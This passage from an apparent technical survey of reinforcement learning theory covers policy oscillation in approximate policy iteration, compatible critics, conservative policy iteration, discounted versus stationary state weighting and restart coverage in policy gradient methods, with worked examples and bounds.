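In the example with two resting points, the update keeps the policy on whichever path it already takes, unless the first policy is a mixture. A policy that goes left keeps going left and earns 0 instead of 2. In the worst case, left leads by exactly 1 whatever the current policy does, so a single update always produces the worse policy.

The fitting error doesn't reflect any of this. The three states on each path are in different groups, so the values of a policy that always takes one path can be fitted exactly on that path. The class can also represent the correct greedy choice, since it only has to give C a higher value than B.

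Suppose the worst-case example starts with the policy that always goes right. The fit gives C its true value of 2, while B takes the value of E, which is 3. Going left therefore appears better by 1, but switching to it lowers the policy's true value by 2. Now that the policy visits B, the fitted value of B drops to its true value of 0. But C is no longer visited and takes the value of D, which is −1. Going left still appears better by 1, so later updates don't correct the mistake.

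Using the new policy's visits as weights wouldn't help in this example. Every policy visits B as often as D, and C as often as E. C and E therefore always have equal shares of their groups' weight, but right wins only if C's share is larger by more than a third. Uniform weights fail too, because both shares are then one half. Counting only B and C would give the correct values of 0 and 2 in all three examples, but no policy visits states in those proportions.

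The examples also depend on how the method obtains the action values in A. A is the only state in its group, so fitting its two action values directly to complete returns would give 0 for left and 2 for right. The failure occurs only if the method looks one step ahead to a shared state value or bootstraps from one.

### Tests of three learning algorithms

Bootstrapping doesn't change the resting points of the examples. Young and Sutton consider function classes that can match every deterministic policy's values exactly on the states it visits, as in the three examples. They prove that, for these classes, every resting point of approximate policy iteration is also a resting point of approximate value iteration with on-policy weights. This is because the fit is already exact in the visited states, so the bootstrapped targets there equal the fitted values and the next round changes nothing.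 For linear classes, the converse also holds.

They also tested algorithms that learn from experience in small steps, running each one 30 times on each example. Q-learning adjusts action values towards the reward plus the highest fitted action value in the next state. Actor-critic methods keep a separate policy and gradually shift it towards actions that are better according to a fitted value function. One actor-critic version fitted values to complete returns, and the other to one-step bootstrapped targets. All the algorithms used a step size of 0.05, and Q-learning took a random action 5% of the time.

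| Example | Q-learning | Actor-critic, complete returns | Actor-critic, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless switching | values and policy oscillate | settles on a mixture of left and right | settles on a mixture of left and right |
| Two resting points | runs split between the two | runs split between the two | more erratic, with some runs at neither |
| Worst case | worse policy | worse policy | worse policy |

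The actor-critic methods stop switching because their policies can change continuously, but they settle on a poor mixture. With complete returns, the fitted values of B and C are equal at ρ = 1/2, where an episode earns 1 on average instead of 2. With bootstrapped targets, the fitted values are equal at the even poorer mixture from the last section, which goes right 29% of the time.

In the worst case, Q-learning at first tended towards the better policy, but with further training its policy suddenly got worse as its values became more accurate for the states it was visiting.

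Making changes gradually doesn't prevent these failures on its own, because each small step still moves, on average, towards the policy that the full update would choose. Young and Sutton note that following the gradient of the expected return, estimated from complete returns, avoids this problem.

### Tests with very small neural networks

A neural network has no fixed groups, but if it is too small to represent every state separately, it has to treat some states alike. To test this, Young and Sutton placed the five states along a line, with A as a single point and B, C, D and E as intervals. Each visit to one of those four states gave the network a random point from its interval. They also subtracted 1 from the reward for the first step, so that the network had to distinguish A from the state that followed.

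The method was a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer. With two hidden units, the network can divide the line into roughly three flat stretches, enough for the three states on one path. Because of the order of the intervals, fitting the right-hand path puts E and B in the same stretch, and fitting the left-hand path does the same to D and C. Four hidden units were enough to avoid this conflict.

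With four units, the method reached good performance on all three examples, although very slowly in the worst case. With two units, the results over 30 runs were:

- **Endless switching:** the fitted values of left and right converged to nearly the same number, the policy kept switching, and the average return fell.
- **Two resting points:** many runs first approached the values of the worse policy, but every run eventually reached the better one. Young and Sutton couldn't tell whether DQN can generally escape in this way or whether it was a quirk of their setup.
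- **Worst case:** most runs settled on the worse policy. In the other 7 of the 30, the two actions had similar fitted values and the policy switched endlessly.

These results date from 2020 and come from networks that the experimenters deliberately made too small. They chose the step size by its performance in the worst-case example with four units, then used it in all the other tests. The tests show that the failure can occur without shared groups, but not how often it occurs in networks of ordinary size.

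Young and Sutton acknowledge that common benchmarks may not reveal the problem because the networks are so large relative to the games. An Atari game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while leading agents at the time could have more than a million parameters, or over 4,000 kilobytes. Young and Sutton expect agents to face worlds much too large for their networks to represent. They also suggest that large networks could show similar effects because training never completes the fit, but their experiments don't test this.

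### A chain where the weights flip

Russo's idealised method fits exact action values, so it would solve all three examples above. To show that the method can also fail when it weights states by the current policy's discounted occupancy, Russo therefore altered the chain of twin states on which uniform weights had failed.

The groups and the action Move are the same as before. Two things are different:

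- Stay now leads from the original state to its twin and from the twin back to the original, so a policy that stays alternates between them.
- The original state now earns the extra ε for staying. In the twin, Stay earns only r(s), the same penalty as on the first chain.

Runs start in an original state 20 times as often as in its twin. Russo sets γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and c = 1/3, and begins with a policy that stays at even positions and moves at odd positions from 3 upwards.

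At an odd position, no run arrives from above, because the policy stays at the position above it. Only runs that start there visit it, so the original state has 20/21 (about 95%) of the group's weight. At an even position, the policy alternates between the two states, so each has close to half the weight.

Now consider an odd position, where the current policy moves down and then stays forever. In the lower group it collects the extra ε on every other step. Staying once before moving down changes the value by

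−c + ε/(1+γ) = 0.17 from the original state

−c − γε/(1+γ) = −0.83 from the twin

Staying once in the original state is profitable because the agent collects ε and then leaves. But the greedy update makes the policy stay at every step, so the agent spends about half its time in the twin.

| Weights within the group | Original | Twin | Average value of Stay minus Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits of the current policy | 95% | 5% | +0.12 |
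| Visits of the policy that stays | about 50% | about 50% | −0.33 |

The fit uses the first row, so the update switches to Stay, but by the performance difference lemma, the change in value depends on the second row. A run that starts at this position loses 0.33 per step, or 33 in total value, compared with the old policy.

At the even positions, Move leads by about 66 (33 at position 2), so the policy switches to Move there. The odd and even positions have now swapped roles, so in the next round the weights are close to equal at the odd positions and 95% to 5% at the even ones, and the update restores the first policy.

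Russo simulated this chain with 400 states (200 positions), with runs more likely to start further up. The method cycled endlessly between poor policies. With these starting states, the loss of the alternating policies works out to about 23 per step, even though action values within a group never differ by more than 1.

Russo demonstrated this failure numerically, with open-source code, but didn't write out a proof. He expected a proof to resemble the one for his first chain. He knew of no earlier result showing such severe degradation when policy changes aren't kept small.

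The update can switch to Stay only if the original state has more than 83% of its group's weight, so uniform weights would avoid the cycle. One update would then produce the policy that moves in every state. On Russo's first chain, by contrast, uniform weights cause the cycle, and visit-based weights avoid it if most runs start in the original states, as they do here. The two chains show that neither weighting is always better with full greedy updates.

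### Earlier findings of oscillation

Researchers had known about policy oscillation for more than two decades before these examples. In 1996, Geoffrey Gordon reported it in SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose targets use the action the policy takes next instead of the best one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000), Gordon proved a limit on how bad the oscillation can get. He showed that with a linear fit and a policy that changes only between episodes, the parameters of one-step SARSA converge with probability one to a bounded region.

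The proof uses the stability of on-policy evaluation. During one episode, the method makes temporal-difference updates for a fixed policy, which on average pull the parameters towards that policy's solution. A finite problem has finitely many greedy policies, so their solutions all lie within a bounded region. The parameters can move from one solution towards another, but they can't diverge. Gordon cautions that the bound is too loose to give much reason to believe the fitted values are useful.

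Bertsekas (2011), in *Approximate Policy Iteration: A Survey and Some New Methods*, explains oscillation by dividing the parameter space into regions, one for each greedy policy. Each policy has a target, which is the parameters obtained by fitting that policy's values. The next policy is the one whose region contains the current policy's target, so the policy stays the same only if its target lies in its own region. Because there are finitely many policies, the method must eventually either stop at one or repeat a cycle.

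His two-state example, converted here from costs to rewards, shows how the same features can lead to either outcome. In state 1, the agent can leave for state 2 and earn nothing, or try to stay, which succeeds with probability close to 1 and earns 1. State 2 always leads back to state 1 and earns nothing. The fit has one parameter, θ, and assigns state 1 the value θ and state 2 the value 2θ. Staying looks better when 1 + γθ exceeds 2γθ, so θ must be below 1/γ, or about 1.01 at γ = 0.99.

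The policy that always leaves earns nothing, so its target is θ = 0, which makes staying look better. The policy that stays spends almost all its time in state 1, so its target is close to θ = 100. That gives state 2 a value of about 200, when its true value is about 99, so leaving looks better. The method therefore cycles between the two policies.

If the reward for staying is −1 instead of +1, both policies become fixed points. The policy that leaves still has a target of θ = 0, and leaving now correctly looks better than staying. The policy that stays has a target near θ = −100, which gives state 2 a value of −200. Leaving then looks even worse than staying, so the policy keeps staying and receives −1 per step.

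Methods that update the policy before finishing the fit behave differently near a boundary between regions. In the version where staying earns 1, θ rises towards 100 until it passes 1.01, then falls towards 0 until it passes 1.01 again. With shrinking step sizes, θ converges to 1.01 while the policy keeps switching, which is called chattering. The limit doesn't represent the value of either policy. Bertsekas points out that users of such a method have to simulate the policies it generated afterwards and select the best.

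### Cycling, several resting points and a bad resting point

Keeping the best policy from a cycle helps only if the cycle includes a good one, as in Young and Sutton's switching example. It doesn't help on Russo's second chain, where both policies in the cycle are bad. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that there is often no way to check how far the policies in a cycle are from optimal. When there are several resting points, the result depends on the first policy, so restarting from different policies can help. It doesn't help in the worst-case example, because every first update leads to the same bad policy.

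Bertsekas shows that if the fitted state values are off by at most δ in every state and the method converges to one policy, that policy's shortfall is at most 2γδ/(1−γ). The classical bound for a method that keeps cycling is larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ). But δ includes the errors in unvisited states. In the worst-case example, the largest error at the resting point is 3, even though the weighted error is zero.

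All three outcomes can occur in one problem. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, ran a variant of DQN with a linear fit on a problem with two states and two actions. The function class contained the optimal action values exactly, and every run started from the same parameters, which gave a nearly optimal policy. One run converged to the optimal policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one oscillated between two worse policies. Being able to represent the optimal values therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the method also has to evaluate other policies along the way.

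Gopalan and Thoppe also give a theory of this behaviour for linear versions of Q-learning and SARSA that draw states from the current policy's stationary distribution. Within each region of parameter space, the policy is fixed and the average update is a linear function of the parameters. At a boundary between regions, the average update can be any mixture of the updates on either side. The parameters can therefore settle either inside a region or on a boundary, where they stop changing but the policy keeps switching. Both outcomes can trap the method at poor policies.

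Keeping a separate value for every state removes the conflict within groups, but how often the method updates each action can still matter. Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, study a method that keeps a table of action values, moves them towards complete returns and changes the policy as it goes. In their experiments, it could settle on a suboptimal solution if it updated the greedy actions much less often than the others. They prove that a version that updates only the first state and action of each episode converges to the optimal values if the step sizes are suitable and it updates all the actions in a state equally often. Some states can still receive far more updates than others, because in a table a state's weight affects only how fast its values are learned.

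How much oscillation harms practical systems remains unclear. Bertsekas gives the example of Tetris, where approximate policy iteration with 22 features reached average scores of a few thousand. A random search over the parameters of the same features reached 600,000 to 900,000, so the features didn't prevent higher scores. Cycling between poor policies is one possible explanation, but nobody had established the cause. Bertsekas also reports that approximate linear programming and a policy gradient method had scored only a few thousand with these features, so oscillation may not be the whole explanation.

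Frequent policy changes in deep reinforcement learning can also have other causes. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) argues that oscillation probably doesn't explain policy churn, the rapid change in the greedy policy during training. The networks it tested should have been large enough to approximate any value function reasonably well, and networks with more or wider layers showed more churn. If limited capacity were the cause, larger networks should have shown less.

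## Do smaller policy steps solve the problem?

On Russo's second chain, the weights match the current policy's visits, but the greedy update changes the policy so much that the visits change too. Smaller updates change the visits less. For an infinitesimal update, the current policy's visits are exactly the right weights, and under state aggregation this leads to a regret bound that doesn't grow with the horizon. But small steps help only if the fitted values give the right direction, and some common methods get it wrong.

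### The policy gradient formula

Write π(a | s) for the probability that policy π takes action a in state s, and let J(π) = (1−γ) Σ_s ρ(s) V_π(s) be its value per step from the starting distribution ρ. For randomised policies, the performance difference lemma becomes

J(π′) − J(π) = Σ_s η_π′(s) Σ_a [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] Q_π(s, a)

Writing η_π′ as η_π plus the shift in visits splits this change into two parts:

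first-order term = Σ_s η_π(s) Σ_a [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] Q_π(s, a)

remainder = Σ_s [η_π′(s) − η_π(s)] Σ_a [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] Q_π(s, a)

Halving a small policy change halves the first-order term but cuts the remainder to about a quarter, because the shift in visits shrinks along with the change in action probabilities. The first-order term therefore determines whether a small enough change helps, and it weights states only by how often the current policy visits them. This term is the policy gradient formula, which *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) established for policies with adjustable parameters.

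Take the crew that never replaces Rawat's machine, with a good machine at the start and γ = 0.9. Suppose it begins to replace a worn machine with some probability:

| Probability of replacing a worn machine | First-order gain per step | True gain per step | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00498 | 0.00490 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.0498 | 0.0428 | 16% |
| 100% | 0.498 | 0.189 | 164% |

Here the remainder only reduces the gain, but on Russo's second chain it can turn a gain into a loss. At an odd position where the current policy always moves, staying has an average advantage of 0.12 over the current visits. If the policy changes only at that position, then the more often it stays, the more time the agent spends in the twin, where staying loses 0.83. The change improves the policy if the probability of staying is below about 16%, with the largest gain near 8%. Above 16% it makes the policy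 worse, and the greedy update sets the probability to 100%.

### An exact gradient from an inaccurate fit

The formula needs the true action values. Under state aggregation, fitted values can replace them without causing any error in the gradient, as long as the fit weights states by discounted occupancy. The reason is that an aggregated policy must change its action probabilities by the same amount, Δ(a | G), in every state of a group G. The group's part of the first-order term is therefore

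Σ_{s in G} η_π(s) Σ_a Δ(a | G) Q_π(s, a) = η_π(G) Σ_a Δ(a | G) Q̂(G, a)

where η_π(G) is the group's total occupancy and Q̂(G, a) is the occupancy-weighted average of the true action values. That average is exactly what the weighted fit produces, so the fitting errors cancel within each group.

A fitted value function with this property is called a compatible critic. Russo credits the general result to Konda and Tsitsiklis and to Sutton and colleagues. Geometrically, the fitting error is perpendicular, under the occupancy weights, to every direction in which the policy class can change.

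In the example from the first section, going left is worth 10 in state A and 0 in state B, and going right is worth 0 in A and 4 in B. If the agent is in A 20% of the time, the fitted values are 2 for left and 3.2 for right. The fitted value of left is wrong by 8 in A, but shifting probability from left to right changes the policy's value at a rate of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 4 = 1.2, which is exactly the difference between the two fitted values. Equal weights would give an estimated rate of −3, so a method using them would move the policy in the wrong direction, however small its steps.

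### Policy iteration with partial updates

Russo uses this property to connect approximate policy iteration with the Frank-Wolfe method, a general optimisation technique. Frank-Wolfe finds the point that maximises a linear approximation of the objective, then moves a fraction α of the way towards it. Applied to J over the aggregated policies, it produces the same sequence of policies as this version of policy iteration:

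1. Fit the action values of the current policy π_t, weighting states by its discounted occupancy.
2. Find the greedy policy π̃ for the fit.
3. Set π_{t+1} = (1−α) π_t + α π̃, so that the new policy follows π̃ with probability α at each step.

The equivalence requires only that the maximisation in each round has a unique solution. It also covers α = 1, the full greedy update, so following the gradient isn't enough by itself. The step must also be small enough for the first-order term to outweigh the remainder.

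Both methods can represent the same policies. Russo notes that choosing actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), for aggregated action values Q, can produce or approach every aggregated policy. Any difference in the results must therefore come from how each method searches.

### A regret bound without the horizon factor

Methods that follow the gradient tend towards a stationary point, a policy from which no allowed direction has a positive first-order term. It may be a local maximum or a saddle point. Russo proves that if every group has some starting probability, an aggregated policy π at a stationary point satisfies

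per-period regret from the worst state ≤ 2ε

where ε is the aggregation error. The proof has three steps.

The first-order term splits into one part per group. At a stationary point, π must therefore be greedy within each group, meaning that it uses only actions with the highest occupancy-weighted average value in that group. Otherwise, shifting probability to a better action would increase J. This step requires every group to have positive occupancy, which the starting probabilities ensure.

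**Nearly greedy in each state.** Let a be an action that π uses in a group, and let b be any other action. Since a has at least as high an average as b, there is some state y in the group where Q_π(y, a) ≥ Q_π(y, b). Action values within a group differ by at most ε, so for every state s in the group

Q_π(s, a) ≥ Q_π(y, a) − ε ≥ Q_π(y, b) − ε ≥ Q_π(s, b) − 2ε

In every state, the policy's action is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best action, when both are followed by π. Repeating the comparison at each later step gives losses of at most 2ε, 2γε, 2γ²ε and so on, which add up to at most 2ε/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ gives the result.

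At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the limit is 2, whereas approximate policy iteration with uniform weights can lose at least 24.75 per step in every round. The lower bound for uniform weights, γε/(4(1−γ)), exceeds 2ε whenever γ is above 8/9. An earlier result by Bhandari and Russo limited the regret at stationary points to κε/(1−γ), where κ compares how often the optimal policy visits each group with the group's starting probability. Without knowing the optimal policy, nobody can guarantee that κ is smaller than the number of groups. With 100 groups and γ = 0.99, the smallest limit anyone can then guarantee from this result is 10,000ε.

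The last two steps of the proof would work for any weights that give every group a positive share. Any aggregated policy that is greedy for the fit to its own values therefore has a per-period regret of at most 2ε. Full greedy updates fail in Russo's chains because they never settle on such a policy. Occupancy weights make the fit agree with the gradient of J, so small enough steps keep increasing J and can't cycle through the same policies.

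The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. Russo gives a convergence result for an idealised method with exact gradients. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, that result covers only step sizes up to 1/39,600. The known convergence rates for many gradient methods also worsen in inverse proportion to the smallest starting probability of any group. Estimating gradients from a limited number of runs adds sampling noise, which the theorem doesn't cover.

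The result may not extend to general linear function classes either. Under aggregation, the policy in one group can change without affecting any other group, but with general linear features, an adjustment that helps in one region can do harm in a distant one. Russo suggests this is why earlier guarantees for such classes depend on how different policies' visits to states compare.

### Conservative policy iteration

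To turn the gradient into a usable step, a method needs a limit on the remainder. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, derived one for conservative policy iteration, which makes the same kind of partial update as Russo's modified method. Let π′ be the proposed greedy policy, and define

A = Σ_s η_π(s) A_π(s, π′(s))

M = max_s |A_π(s, π′(s))|

A is the average advantage of the proposed actions over the current policy's visits, and M is the largest advantage or disadvantage in any state. With values converted to those used here, the improvement from mixing in a share α of π′ satisfies

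J(new policy) − J(π) ≥ α [A − 2αγM / (1−γ(1−α))]

The bound follows from counting deviations. With probability (1−α)^t, the new policy has followed π in every choice by time t, so the state has the same distribution as under π. Otherwise, the average advantage can be lower by at most 2M. Discounting these possible losses and adding them up gives the second term in the brackets. Kakade and Langford state that a two-state example attains the bound for every α.

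If A is positive and rewards lie between 0 and R, choosing α = (1−γ)²A/(4R) guarantees an improvement of at least (1−γ)²A²/(8R) per step. Adding 0.5 to every reward in the machine example makes R equal to 1.5 without changing the advantages. If the crew never replaces the machine, the formula then gives α = 0.08% and a guaranteed gain of 0.0002, while the full update would gain 0.189. The more detailed bound guarantees improvement for any α below about 7.7%.

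Unlike a greedy update from fitted values, this method estimates A from complete runs before changing the policy, and stops if the estimate is too small. The proposed policy can therefore choose bad actions in some states, as long as its average advantage is positive. The improvement applies to J measured from the restart distribution used in training. Kakade and Langford warn that, within a restricted policy class, the best policy from those starting states can do badly from the starting states that matter in use.

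Small steps are safer but much slower. Scherrer bounds the number of rounds by 72γV²/δ², where V is the largest possible value and δ is both the average shortfall of the approximate greedy choice and the stopping tolerance. For rewards of at most 1 in size, γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, the bound is about 713,000 rounds. Approximate policy iteration comes close to its own, weaker guarantee after 461 rounds. Scherrer reports that a fixed step such as α = 0.1 works well in practice and is simpler because it doesn't require an estimate of A. He expects a small enough fixed step to preserve steady improvement, but doesn't prove it.

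### Small steps with the wrong critic

In Young and Sutton's tests, actor-critic methods with a step size of 0.05 still settled on the worse policy. The critics fitted state values, then evaluated an action in A by looking one step ahead to the fitted value of B or C. This didn't provide the compatible fit of action values that the policy gradient formula needs.

In the worst-case example, shifting probability towards going right improves the return at a rate of 2. But the critic's fitted values always make going right look worse by 1, so every small step moves the policy the wrong way.

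Occupancy weights don't prevent this, because the errors in B and E cancel only in their group's weighted average, and the update in A uses the fitted value of B alone. A compatible critic would fit the two action values in A directly and get them right.

The policy gradient method with complete returns avoids this problem. Young and Sutton note that, with this method, the best policy in the class is always a fixed point, and suitably shrinking steps rule out cycles. The method can still stop at a local optimum, and complete returns are noisy, which is the main reason for using a critic.

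Longer runs of observed rewards are a compromise. Dong, Wang and Cui (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory*, analyse a method that collects T transitions before each update. It estimates the advantage of an action from the rewards up to the end of the batch, adds the critic's value for the final state, and subtracts its value for the state where the action was taken. Errors in the subtracted value have no effect on average, because they are the same for every action. Errors in the final value do matter, with an average weight of

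γ(1−γ^T) / ((1−γ)T)

At γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.99 for T = 1, 0.63 for T = 100 and 0.10 for T = 1,000.

### Changing the evaluation instead of the step

Partial updates limit the harm from changing the policy, but the guarantee of improvement still requires a reliable estimate of the advantage. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* proposes a different kind of evaluation, called reliable policy iteration, that never overestimates the current policy. For action values f, let

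(T_π f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) f(s′, a′)

In each round, the method considers only functions f in the class that are at least as high as the previous estimate and satisfy f ≤ T_π f for every state and action. It picks the one farthest from the previous estimate, then makes an ordinary greedy update.

The condition f ≤ T_π f makes f a lower bound on the true action values, because repeated applications of T_π never lower f and converge to Q_π. A greedy update chooses the actions with the highest values under f, so f satisfies the same condition for the new policy and is also a lower bound on that policy's values. The estimates therefore never fall from one round to the next, and the policy's true value can fall, but not below the current estimate.

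This guarantee holds for any closed function class and any choice of weights. If the method measures distance by weighted absolute differences, it picks the allowed function closest to Q_π under those weights. The weights still affect which policy comes next, but they can't cause an overestimate in a rarely visited state.

However, the estimates can be too pessimistic to be useful. Suppose the action values in the example with states A and B are one-time rewards that end the run. A group's estimate can't exceed the lowest reward in the group, so both actions get an estimate of at most 0. The method then has no basis for preferring right, even if the agent is in B 80% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the method can stagnate if the function class contains no allowed improvement, and presents this as the tradeoff for avoiding harmful updates.

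A conservative version mixes a share α of the greedy policy into the current one, choosing α to maximise a lower bound on the new policy's value. The paper describes this as a guarantee of improvement at each step, but the new policy can still be worse than the old one, because the paper measures improvement from a pessimistic estimate of the old policy's value rather than from its true value.

The paper also proves a bound on the conservative version's shortfall after k rounds, which shrinks in proportion to 1/k down to a level that depends on the fitting error. The proof assumes that every policy produced during the process spends at least a share Δ of its discounted time on each state-action pair that the optimal policy uses. For Δ = 0.01, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound drops below the largest possible shortfall only after about three billion rounds.

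The experiments are more encouraging, although they support the new evaluation more than the smaller steps. On an inventory problem with 2,500 state-action pairs and 75 random features, the version with full greedy updates learned fastest and had the best average final performance over 100 runs. Conservative policy iteration had more accurate value estimates but worse policies. The full-update version also did best on a 50-state chain, where conservative policy iteration was very slow. But the chain has only 100 state-action pairs and the fit used 90 features, so it was close to storing a separate value for each pair.

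The neural network version replaces the strict conditions with penalties in the training loss of DDPG, an actor-critic method from 2015. In five simulated robot tasks with five runs each, it matched or outperformed the original DDPG. On Walker2d its average final return was 320, compared with 200 for DDPG, but on Ant the difference was small relative to the variation between runs. The value estimates mostly stayed below the observed returns, although penalties don't guarantee this.

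### Discounted or stationary visits

Common implementations, including those of PPO, weight states by undiscounted visits instead of the discounted occupancy in the formula. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) gives stability and lower variance as the reasons, and says that such methods lose the guarantees of stochastic gradient methods. These implementations still use discounted action values, and *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this combination matches neither the discounted formula nor the formula for long-run average reward.

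Dong and colleagues give an example with two states, 0 and 1, where the difference matters. Action 0 leads to state 0 and gives no reward. Action 1 leads to state 1 and gives a reward of −3/4 from state 0 and 1/4 from state 1. Runs start in state 0, γ is 1/2, and the policy must choose action 1 with the same probability p in both states.

At p = 1/2, action 1 is worse than action 0 by 1/2 in state 0 and better by 1/2 in state 1. The policy spends half its time in each state in the long run, so under stationary weights the two effects cancel and the update is zero. The discounted occupancy is instead 3/4 for state 0 and 1/4 for state 1, so the average advantage is −1/4. Dong and colleagues adjust p through a logistic function, whose slope at p = 1/2 is 1/4, so the true gradient is −1/16.

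The policy should therefore choose action 1 less often. The policy's discounted value per step is −1/4 at p = 1/2 and 0 at p = 0. For p between 1/2 and 3/4, the stationary-weighted update has the wrong sign and moves the policy towards p = 1, where the discounted value is again −1/4. If the objective is long-run average reward, p = 1 is best and the gradient at p = 1/2 is +1/16, so the update of zero at p = 1/2 is wrong for both objectives.

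Smaller steps, more updates and longer batches don't remove this error. Slow mixing isn't the cause either, because the chain reaches its stationary distribution after one step. But the error shrinks as the horizon grows, as does the mismatch in PPO. At p = 1/2, the gap between the stationary-weighted update and the discounted gradient is (1−γ)/8, which is 0.00125 at γ = 0.99. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) also describes stationary weights as suitable for fitting discounted values only as γ approaches one.

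A method can remove the mismatch by multiplying each sample's contribution by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the start of the run. At γ = 0.99, a sample from step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one from the first step. The later part of a long run therefore contributes little, and the gradient estimate becomes noisier.

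## What happens in states the current policy rarely visits?

Small steps along an exact gradient can still leave a policy far from optimal. The gradient weights the advantages in each state by the share of time the current policy spends there, so a state that gets one in a million visits has almost no influence on the update, even if a different action there would be much better. A gradient near zero may mean that the policy is nearly optimal, or only that it rarely reaches the states where it could improve.

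### A chain with a distant reward

Bhandari and Russo (2019) illustrate this in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* with a chain of states, partly inspired by an example from Kakade and Langford. Every run starts in the leftmost state, and the agent can move left or right in every state. Moving left from the leftmost state or right from the rightmost state keeps the agent in place. Each step earns −1 in the leftmost state, 0 in the rightmost and −2 everywhere else.

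With 20 states and γ = 0.99, the policy that always moves right has a value of −0.34 per step. The policy that always moves left stays at the start and earns −1 per step, so its regret is 0.66 per step. The always-left policy is still a local maximum. It never visits the other 19 states, so they contribute zero to the gradient. In the first state, moving right once has an advantage of −0.99, because the agent spends one step in a worse state and then comes back.

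Some randomness in the policy hardly helps. If the policy moves right with probability one quarter in every state, and each run ends with probability 1% after every step to mirror the discounting, about one run in 49 million reaches the last state. This policy spends about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its discounted time there, compared with 83% for the optimal policy. No advantage on this chain can exceed 200, so the last state adds at most 8 × 10⁻⁸ to the gradient's predicted gain per step. In the states near the start, which the policy visits constantly, moving left has the higher advantage.

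Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a general version for a chain where the only reward is at the far end and one of four actions leads towards it. They consider policies that give every action a nonzero probability but give this one a probability below one quarter in every state. With 602 states and γ ≈ 0.998, the gradient's length is below 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy loses at least 0.125 per step. On longer chains, many of the higher derivatives are similarly small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions don't help.

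### Restarting in more states

The usual remedy is to start training runs from many different states. Let μ be this restart distribution, and keep ρ for the starting states that matter in use. In training, the discounted occupancy η_π then describes runs that start from μ instead of ρ. A fixed share 1−γ of its weight comes from μ, and the remaining share γ depends on where the policy goes, so each state s has weight at least (1−γ)μ(s) under any policy.

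On the 20-state chain, uniform restarts give the last state a share of at least 0.0005, over a million times its share under the policy that moves right a quarter of the time. The policy that always moves left is then no longer a local maximum. In the last state, moving right has an advantage of 1.15 because it keeps the agent where steps carry no penalty, so the gradient now raises its probability. Once the policy always moves right there, moving right from the state before has an advantage of about 115, so improvement can spread back towards the start.

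The guaranteed share is still small, and it shrinks as the horizon grows. At γ = 0.99 with 100 equally likely groups of states, it is 0.0001 per group. If the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in a group that the current policy avoids, it can therefore visit that group about 10,000 times as often as the current policy does. Spreading the restarts over the groups contributes a factor of 100, and the horizon contributes another factor of 100.

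Broad restarts can also put weight on the wrong states. On Russo's first chain, full greedy updates can keep cycling between bad policies if training restarts as often in the twins as in the original states.

### The mismatch term in the bounds

The ratio of visits enters the theory through a short argument that builds on the performance difference lemma. Let g(s) be the largest advantage of any action in state s under the current policy π. Let C∗ be the mildest coefficient from the earlier comparison of algorithms, here the largest ratio of η_π∗(s) to μ(s), with the optimal policy's runs starting from ρ. Then

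per-period regret from ρ ≤ Σ_s η_π∗(s) g(s) ≤ C∗/(1−γ) × Σ_s η_π(s) g(s)

The second step holds because η_π∗(s) is at most C∗μ(s), and μ(s) is at most η_π(s)/(1−γ). The last sum is the largest gain per step that the gradient predicts for any change of policy. A small gradient therefore guarantees a good policy only if C∗/(1−γ) isn't too large. With C∗ = 100 and γ = 0.99, a predicted gain of 0.00001 still allows a regret of 0.1.

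Agarwal and colleagues use this inequality to bound how long gradient ascent takes when the policy has a separate probability for every state and action. With S states, k actions and rewards between 0 and 1, some policy along the way has a per-period regret of at most δ after

64γSk C∗² / ((1−γ)⁴ δ²)

rounds. On the 20-state chain with uniform restarts, C∗ is 16.5. After rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, the bound for δ = 0.1 is about 7 × 10¹⁵ rounds. If every run starts in the leftmost state, C∗ is infinite and there is no guarantee at all. The actual number of rounds may be far smaller, but the result for the long chain shows that some condition on coverage is necessary for methods that judge a policy by the size of its gradient.

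Bhandari and Russo apply the same inequality to restricted policy classes. Let b be the largest gap between the full greedy improvement and the best improvement within the class, averaged over the states the current policy visits. At a stationary point, no change within the class gives a first-order gain, so a full greedy update would gain at most b under the same average. The per-period regret is therefore at most C∗b/(1−γ). If the class always contains the greedy improvement, b is zero and every stationary point is optimal, provided the restarts cover the states the optimal policy visits.

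C∗ isn't always the right measure of coverage. Bhandari and Russo show that a smaller constant can sometimes replace it:

- In optimal stopping, an agent watches a series of offers and decides when to accept one. Its choices don't affect the offers still to come. If training restarts from the stationary distribution of the process without stopping, the constant is at most 1, and simulating the process is enough to draw these states.
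- In linear-quadratic control, the next state is linear in the state and action, and costs are quadratic. The restarts only have to vary enough in every direction of the state space, because the value functions are quadratic too. They don't have to resemble the optimal policy's visits.

### Removing the visit weights from the update

A different update can remove the visits from the calculation altogether. The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities in the states the policy visits. With a separate parameter for every state and action, this cancels the visit weights exactly, and the new probability of action a in state s is proportional to

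π(a | s) × exp(step size × A_π(s, a) / (1−γ))

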